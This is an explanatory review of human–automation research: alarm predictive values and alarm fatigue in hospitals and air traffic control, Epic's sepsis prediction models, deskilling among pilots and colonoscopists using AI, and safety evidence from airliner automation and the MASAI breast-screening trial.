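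The hit rate is the share of real events that the alarm catches, the base rate is how common those events are, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set the alarm off. Here, the share of alarms that signal a real event is 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.04995), or 1.9%. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same argument about cars: because crashes are rare, even a sensitive warning system with few false positives will mostly sound when no crash is coming.

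For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold can achieve this, but the alarm then misses more emergencies. The next table shows this trade-off for the same sensor, assuming its readings follow a bell curve in both harmless and dangerous cases.

| False-positive rate | Emergencies caught, of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 cases | Share of alarms that are real |
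|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | nearly 100 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |

To make its alarms believable with this sensor, a hospital would have to accept missing about one emergency in five. Otherwise it needs a better sensor, or a way to limit the alarm to higher-risk patients, among whom emergencies are more common.

Silence is much more informative. With the 5% setting, the alarm stays silent in 94,906 cases, and only one of them is an emergency. People can therefore learn to trust a silent alarm completely. But silence is evidence only while the alarm works, and the Ohio grid operators' alarms failed in 2003.

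Few people work out predictive values correctly in their heads. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral thesis on how people use alarms, describes a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians what a positive test result meant for a patient. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when they saw the figures as probabilities and in 46% when they saw the same figures as counts of people.

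### When an alarm is worth checking

An alarm with a low predictive value can still be worth checking. Checking an alarm, like checking any machine's output, is worthwhile if the harm it prevents on average outweighs the time it takes. If one alarm in 51 is real and each check takes a minute, staff spend an average of 51 minutes on checks for every emergency they catch. Catching a cardiac arrest is easily worth that time. Schuler credits his supervisor, Jessie Yang, with a rule that favours acting at once when the predictive value is high enough, because checking would then only waste time.

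Some people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real, a habit psychologists call probability matching. If 2% of alarms are real, they would answer one alarm in 50, and unless they could tell real alarms from false ones, they would also answer only one real emergency in 50. Others respond to every alarm or to none.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which in these studies has the narrower meaning of getting on with other work while the alarm is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

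Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge left its safe range and they had to press a key. One group had no aid, and another had a computer voice that announced every failure with no false alarms. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also raised false alarms on 32 of the 40 harmless trials. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right on 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

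| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond to a failure, in seconds | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy in telling failures from harmless trials (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The students with the false-alarm aid responded to 93% of its correct alarms, but slowly, probably because they looked at the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false ones. Misses did not reduce compliance. When the aid that missed failures did raise an alarm, students pressed the key as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

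False alarms also made students rely less on the aid when it was silent. The third group's aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke, but even before any alarm sounded they steered worse than students with no aid. Dixon and colleagues suggested that people notice a false alarm at once and find it annoying but may not notice a miss, so false alarms may lower trust in the whole system. The experiment had only eight students in each group, and more than half of the false-alarm aid's alarms were real, a much higher share than for many hospital alarms.

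Other experiments have found people more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. In one by Gérard and Manzey (2010), cited by Schuler, people followed alarms without checking about 25% less often when the share of alarms that were real fell from 90% to 70%. Their reliance on silence dropped by the same amount when the share of silences that were safe fell only from 98% to 93%.

Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people did another task while using an imperfect alarm. When more of the alarms were real, people checked them less and more often followed them without checking. When fewer than about 70% were real, checking was more common than following without checking. This is some evidence that people respond sensibly to poor alarms when they can check them, although only three of the studies reported how often people checked.

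Wickens and Dixon (2007) had found a similar figure in an earlier synthesis, estimating that people do better with no aid than with one that is right less than about 70% of the time. Both imperfect aids in the 2006 experiment were less accurate than that, and students given them did worse on average than students with no aid.

Their 70%, however, is how often the aid is right overall, including when it correctly stays silent. The alarm in the worked example is right in 95% of cases, well above that threshold, but only 2% of its alerts are real. Researchers usually make failures common in laboratory experiments so that they can observe enough of them in an hour. A threshold estimated this way is a poor guide to an alarm for something that happens once in 1,000 cases.

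### Air traffic controllers who did not ignore alerts

When two aircraft seem likely to pass too close together, a conflict alert appears on the air traffic controller's radar screen. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 alerts from five US control centres. They found that 47% were false. Yet controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Many controllers had acted before the alert appeared.

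The controllers were already watching the aircraft on their screens, so they often knew about a problem before the alert. A nurse in the corridor cannot see a patient behind a door. Also, about half the alerts were real, a far higher share than on most hospital wards. The comparison covered only five centres, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Other estimates of false alerts in air traffic control are higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in US centres handling aircraft en route were nuisances. The estimate is based partly on whether controllers responded, so it may include correct alerts about problems they had already solved. In one West African system, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts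 of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The US results cannot show how controllers behave when almost no alert is real.

### Alarms and warnings in hospitals

Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most only appeared on a screen, but 187 a day sounded at each bed. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

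A nurse looking after two such patients would hear roughly 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift. Spending a minute on each would take more than three hours, so she has to choose which to check, even though each check might be worthwhile on its own. Christine Paine and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of monitor alarms and found that the share needing action ranged from less than 1% to 26%.

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when, in the previous two hours, they had been exposed to more alarms about a patient's condition that needed no action. Such alarms made up 87% of alarms about the patient's condition in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward. Busier periods might explain part of the delay, but the cry-wolf effect predicts this pattern.

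Some of the missed alarms were real. In a 2013 safety alert, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related events reported to it between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. The causes included alarm fatigue and alarms that staff had switched off, set badly or could not hear. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the true number is probably much higher.

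Doctors and pharmacists override most drug warnings, as the resident and the pharmacist did in San Francisco. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and found override rates between 49% and 96%. Many overrides are reasonable. For example, a warning about two drugs that a patient has safely taken together for years is correct but useless. When Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined outpatient prescriptions, doctors had overridden about 53% of the warnings, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The other half are worrying, and an override rate alone does not distinguish them from the appropriate ones.

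Making warnings hard to dismiss can also hurt patients. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned some clinicians to receive an almost unavoidable warning against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Those clinicians gave up the combination 57% of the time, compared with 14% for clinicians without the warning. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

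### Predicting sepsis

In 2018 Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, released its first model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In the 2021 Michigan test, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 6,971 of 38,455 patients, or 18%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

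Epic's own tests had shown better results, partly because the company identified sepsis from billing codes. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Some of the first model's signals also came too late. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the model drew on information, such as treatments, that appears only once doctors suspect sepsis. Doctors who get alerts based on their own suspicions have little reason to pay attention to later ones.

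Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems while the first version ran unseen alongside it. The new model's area under the curve, on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Wong and colleagues then set the alert thresholds at each site so that each model caught 60% of cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

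Most alerts are still false, despite the gain. The model was best at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where only 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis and 20% of flagged patients had it. In Oregon the model was less accurate, but sepsis was more common, at 6.4% of patients, and 26% of flagged patients had it.

These figures count each patient once, but staff see alerts as they arrive, and the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, hospitals would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three Boston-area hospitals that had not trained the model on their own data. Counting by prediction instead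 of by patient raised the number of false alerts for each true one from six to 24 and lowered the area under the curve from 0.86 to 0.62.

Training a sepsis model locally does not eliminate false alarms. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained model on 198,494 visits at nine hospitals without showing its scores to staff. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, the model also flagged 19% of patients without sepsis, and about one in nine flagged patients had it.

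By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second version of the software and more than 100 organisations still using the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a 2026 analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools gave the sepsis model an average score of 0.65. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models.

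### Does cutting alarms help patients?

Hospitals can remove many alarms by changing settings. At Boston Medical Center, Deborah Whalen and colleagues (2014) stopped the monitors in one heart unit from sounding for minor changes in heart rate, and changed the remaining alarms so that staff had to answer them. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the hospital recorded no harm from missed heart problems. The study compared only one unit before and after the change, and such harm is rare enough that a single unit could easily have had none by chance.

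Studies with stronger designs have found smaller effects. In a randomised trial on children's wards, Bonafide and colleagues (2018) had staff at daily safety meetings discuss the patients with the most alarms. Alarms fell for those children, but the wards' overall alarm rates did not change, largely because staff discussed too few patients. Paine's review concluded that several methods might reduce alarms safely, but that researchers had not tested them well enough to rule out unintended harm.

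Muting repeated alerts is another common remedy, but it can hide useful ones. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make them much more reliable. When Tuttle and colleagues modelled the same rule, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often set off an early alert that counts as false, and the silence after it hides the later alert that would have been in time.

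An alert system can also save lives even if most of its alerts are false. In the SCREEN trial, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced electronic sepsis screening to hospital wards in a random order, a design that Critical Care Reviews calls a stepped-wedge trial. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days. Patients with an alert were more likely to receive fluids and a blood test for lactate, a warning sign in sepsis, so staff were responding to the alerts.

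Two machine-learning systems have also had promising results, though in studies with weaker designs. Deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after an emergency department introduced an alert for nurses, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, a literature review. In a study of a system called TREWS, covering more than 590,000 visits, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts doctors acted on within three hours than among those whose alerts went unanswered. Doctors may have responded fastest when the illness was most obvious and easiest to treat, so the alert may not account for the whole difference.

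## Do people lose their skills when a machine does the work?

People lose some skills when a machine does the work, and some fade faster than others. Airline pilots tested in simulators could mostly still control an aircraft by hand, though those with little recent practice flew less precisely. They did much worse at keeping track of a flight without a computer. The main studies of doctors have reached different conclusions about whether AI weakens their ability to recognise patterns, such as a growth on a video of the bowel.

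To show that people have lost skill, researchers need to compare them with their own performance before the machine arrived, or with similar people who never had it. Most of the studies of pilots make neither comparison, so they show how well pilots fly now but not whether they used to fly better.

### Controlling an aircraft by hand

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots retained most of their skill at scanning the instruments and moving the controls, but their ability to recall procedures, picture the aircraft's position and do mental calculations declined significantly.

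Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for a similar pattern among 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew parts of a trip on autopilot, parts by hand with the flight director's guidance bars, and parts by hand from the basic instruments. A second pilot did routine tasks when asked but gave no advice.

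Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but the group still controlled the aircraft reasonably well. While descending to the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in one of 48 cases on autopilot and in five of 48 with each kind of hand flying, a difference that chance could explain. They did worst when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with one kind of hand flying.

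Skilled pilots may be more willing to volunteer for studies of manual flying. For *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues instead had a European airline schedule randomly chosen pilots for the test as part of their duties. The 57 pilots approached Munich in a simulator in the early morning and had to land by hand because the researchers had disabled the autopilot and flight director. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days and the first officers 16.6.

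The captains were also about 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice was not the only difference between the groups. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, later tested 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet was the best predictor of accuracy. Recent practice predicted accuracy much better than total flying hours or time since flight school did.

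Casner and colleagues found pilots' hand-flying skills mostly intact, while both German studies found that they had eroded. The results differ partly because Casner and colleagues counted a departure from the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, a looser limit than the one for licensing. Pilots who lack practice probably lose precision well before they lose the ability to land safely.

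Long-haul pilots rarely land, whatever equipment is on board, so these results are better evidence about the effect of practice than about the effect of automation. Haslbeck and colleagues describe more direct evidence on automation from a 1995 experiment by Veillette, in which airline pilots used to automated cockpits strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path than pilots used to less automated ones. In a 2008 study by Gillen, pilots rated their flying skills more highly than their performance in the simulator justified, so pilots may not notice when their skills decline.

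### Keeping track of the flight

Casner and colleagues also had the 747 pilots navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and a chart. All 16 had been trained to do this, but none still practised it. They could work the equipment, and all but one tuned the beacon correctly. But many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles when judging the point at which a pilot must give up a landing. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot finished without an error of this kind.

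The researchers then gave the pilots faulty instruments and disabled the alerts that normally signal a fault. In one test every airspeed reading was wrong, much as on Air France flight 447. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen responded by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

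In another test only the pilot's own altimeter was wrong. Eleven pilots checked it against the others in the cockpit, and five did not. All five who did not check left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of those who checked. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better in these tests than those who had not.

About every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and to set off the stall warning repeatedly (0.76).

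Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the ability to navigate themselves. But pilots who are easily distracted may always have navigated worse, and testing 16 pilots once cannot show which explanation is right. If Casner and colleagues are right, pilots could keep the skill by following what the computer does, though earlier research found that people struggle to pay attention to a system that seldom fails.

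### The 2026 warning to private pilots

In a November 2026 briefing, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US group of regulators and industry that studies accidents outside the airlines, warned that autopilot use and declining hand-flying skill can contribute to accidents in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports about 40 such accidents in a typical year, about half of them fatal. An autopilot can hold altitude while ice builds up on the wings or the fuel becomes unbalanced, so the pilot may not notice the problem. Some autopilots in small aircraft also cannot compare the aircraft's position with the terrain.

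The committee drew these conclusions from accidents and did not test pilots' skills over time, so the briefing identifies contributing factors but does not measure a decline. Other causes also matter. In 11 of the 41 terrain accidents the committee studied, pilots flying by sight continued into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 accidents were fatal.

The FAA's *CFIT/Automation Overreliance* (2022) had already reported the view of the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC) that reliance on automation precedes controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents, and added that better cockpit technology had dramatically reduced their number. GAJSC's *Overreliance on Automation*, an outline for a 2025 safety campaign, said more cautiously that a significant number of fatal accidents in which pilots lost control "may have been" caused partly by reliance on automation.

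### Spotting growths in the bowel

The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a good measure of pattern recognition. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer. Polyp-detecting AI software raised the rate by about eight percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials.

Three studies have examined whether doctors who have used AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies find fewer when they work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found a decline in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, did not, and neither did Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

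| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four Polish centres, 2021–22 | One Japanese centre, 2021–23 | Three Norwegian clinics, 2021–25 |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, of whom seven had done 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 4,712, half with AI | 5,013, about a third with AI |
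| Comparison | Three months before AI arrived and three months after, when doctors used it on some days | Trend over three years, with and without AI | The same doctors before AI, with it, and after its removal |
| Measure | At least one adenoma found | At least one adenoma found | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more found |
| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

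The six-point fall in the Polish study is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist objected that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance over so few examinations. That is a good reason to ignore the study's figures for individual doctors, but chance affects the combined result for all 19 much less.

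A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and noted that the later patients were more often men, which should have raised the detection rate. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and those from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas.

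When the Polish doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before the software arrived. This could be because they were searching so much less carefully that the software did not make up for it, or because fewer of these patients had adenomas.

If the doctors had lost skill, trials may overstate the software's benefit. In the second period, AI appeared to raise the detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, but that was still below the 28.4% the doctors had managed before AI was introduced. In some trials, doctors in the control group also use AI on other days, so Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of its apparent benefit comes from those doctors getting worse at working without it.

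Okumura and colleagues installed AI in half of their examination rooms and matched each patient examined with it to a similar patient examined without it. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others did not change significantly. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and this could hide a loss of skill. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI for comparison. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) also describes the study as non-randomised.

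A dispute about cancer detection raises another doubt about the Japanese study. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that its doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have needed software to see them, and Okumura thought that unmeasured differences between the patients were the likelier cause. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the matching did not make the two groups of patients fully comparable.

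The Norwegian study tested whether a loss of skill lasts by taking the software away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss may appear while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. If so, a hospital that keeps its AI would still have a problem whenever the software was off or missed something.

The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian doctors recorded only polyps they estimated at 5 mm or more, so the study would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination after AI arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062). A loss limited to small growths would fit both results and would matter less for preventing cancer. But advanced adenomas are uncommon, so the Polish study could easily have missed a change in them.

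The Norwegian study was also too small to exclude a moderate loss. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that experienced and inexperienced doctors each needed to do 688 examinations per phase, as a group, to detect a change of five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors did only 476 in the last phase, and one of them did 14. The experienced doctors did enough, and their rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, but the true rate after removal could still have been as low as about 23%. The fall in the Polish study could have been less than two points. Both studies are therefore compatible with a real loss of two to five points among experienced doctors.

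Replying to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as a way of generating hypotheses. In one of these letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the apparent loss may be "skill reallocation". A doctor who leaves the spotting to AI might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. This is possible, but the Polish study measured neither. In an October 2026 review of research on AI in diagnosis, Sánchez found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study.

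Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then swap the groups. Both groups would do some examinations without AI throughout, so a change in the mix of patients would affect them equally, and the swap would show whether a lost skill returns. The researchers would need laboratory results for growths of every size and a record of how long each doctor spent searching, which the Polish study lacked.

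The trial would also have to be large. By the usual calculation, researchers need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 for a fall half that size. The true numbers would be higher because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results, so the trial would need many doctors as well as many patients.

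### Trainees who may never learn the skill

A person who learns with a machine from the start may never acquire the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", and uses "mis-skilling" for learning an AI's errors as if they were correct. The NASA simulator study of 747 pilots cannot show whether never-skilling happens, because all 16 pilots had considerable training in flying by hand before they came to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold if airlines reduced that training. Bainbridge had a similar worry about process operators who had never run a plant by hand.

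In medicine, an editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that trainees could come to depend on polyp-detecting AI, which would hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov raised a similar concern in another letter about the Polish study. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, and feared that trainees would learn to look for the software's markings instead of polyps.

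In the most direct test so far, doctors who had trained with AI did better without it than doctors who had trained without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six doctors at one centre in Poland, three trained with AI and three without, and examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more of the flat growths that are easily missed, in 12.5% of patients against 7.1%. Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's frequent alerts, including false ones, taught trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

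But each group had only three doctors, so one talented or careless trainee could account for much of the gap. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. The six doctors were also not randomly assigned to their groups, and they had different mentors.

Experiments on other medical skills are also fairly encouraging. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, learners practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert would take, and they did better than a control group when tested without the AI. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, which pooled 12 randomised trials of simulation training, found that AI-assisted teaching was significantly better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures,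 but not for assessing and diagnosing patients.

In the stitching experiment, the learners did the task themselves and the AI guided their movements. Software that finds a polyp or identifies a disease does part of the diagnostic work that the trainee is supposed to learn, so AI's success in teaching surgical technique is weak evidence that it does no harm to trainees learning diagnosis. Orzeszko's trainees had also each done at least 500 colonoscopies under the supervision of experienced doctors. Those supervisors had learned to find polyps before the software existed, but trainees will eventually be taught by doctors who learned after it was introduced.

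## Does more automation make critical systems safer?

More automation has probably made critical systems safer on average. The evidence is best for airliners, whose fatal accidents have become much rarer as aircraft have become more automated, and for breast screening, where radiologists using AI found more cancers in a large randomised trial. Researchers still dispute whether people cope worse with a failure when the machine has been doing more of the work. The worst failures are also so rare that it is hard to measure how often they happen.

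### Airliners

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations. The table gives each generation's average fatal accident rate over the ten years ending in the last year plotted. Airbus counts an accident as fatal if anyone died or was seriously injured.

| Generation | In service from | What it added | Fatal accidents per million flights |
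|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with built-in limits | 0.04 (2025) |

Accidents in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent in the third generation of aircraft than in the second. Airbus credits better navigation equipment and terrain warning systems. Accidents in which pilots lost control in flight were 91% less frequent in the fourth generation than in the third. Airbus credits this drop to fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits.

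Automation doesn't explain the whole fall in accident rates, because training, regulation and safety practices improved over the same decades, as Airbus acknowledges. Comparing third- and fourth-generation jets over the same ten years removes much of this problem, and the fourth generation's accident rate was still less than a third of the third generation's. But airlines that fly older jets may also have less money for training and maintenance, or use more difficult airports.

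Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, so the two crashes in which MCAS pushed the nose down count toward that generation's rate. It leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. Including it would add less than 0.01 to the fourth generation's rate.

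The case for terrain warnings is stronger. Over 20 years, the share of flights by aircraft without the warnings and modern navigation computers fell from 32% to 1%, a drop of about 97%. The rate of fatal flights into terrain fell by 94%. The two drops would be this close if nearly all such accidents happened to aircraft without the equipment. Those aircraft were older in other ways too, but the warning equipment directly addresses the danger by showing pilots a map of ground ahead that they may not know is there.

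Collision warning systems tell crews to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close, but their benefit depends on pilots following the instructions. In 2002, an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after the airliner's crew obeyed a controller who told them to descend while their warning system was telling them to climb. The systems also don't give these instructions close to the ground, where an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

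### Breast screening

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) gives clearer evidence of cause because it randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also advised the radiologists, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

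The first analysis, of 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, Sánchez reports. A later analysis found 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, or 29% more, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do. False alarms did not rise significantly. These figures appear in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The paper also gives the latest results, in which screening with AI caught a share of all cancers about 6.7 percentage points higher than screening without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

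Interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure and may have been better. The AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, but screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in that group. Most of those extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening.

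Finding such a cancer early may save a woman's life, or it may lead to treatment for a tumour that would never have harmed her. The expert panel thinks the first is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next rounds of screening will provide a better test, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in those women if AI led to earlier detection of cancers that would have grown.

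Because the trial was randomised, the extra detections can be credited to the new arrangement as a whole, but the effect of sorting the examinations cannot be separated from that of the advice. The trial also did not show how the software would perform without a radiologist. Newer software may sort better. In a comparison of two versions, the newer one gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. But both gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists most need help to find.

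### Does a higher degree of automation cost more when it fails?

These gains came from systems with very different degrees of automation. A terrain warning leaves the response to the pilot, while fly-by-wire can override the pilot's inputs. Many researchers expect that the more a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

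Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and calculated the correlation between the ranking and each outcome. A correlation of 1 would mean the outcome rose at every step, and −1 that it fell at every step.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
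|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |

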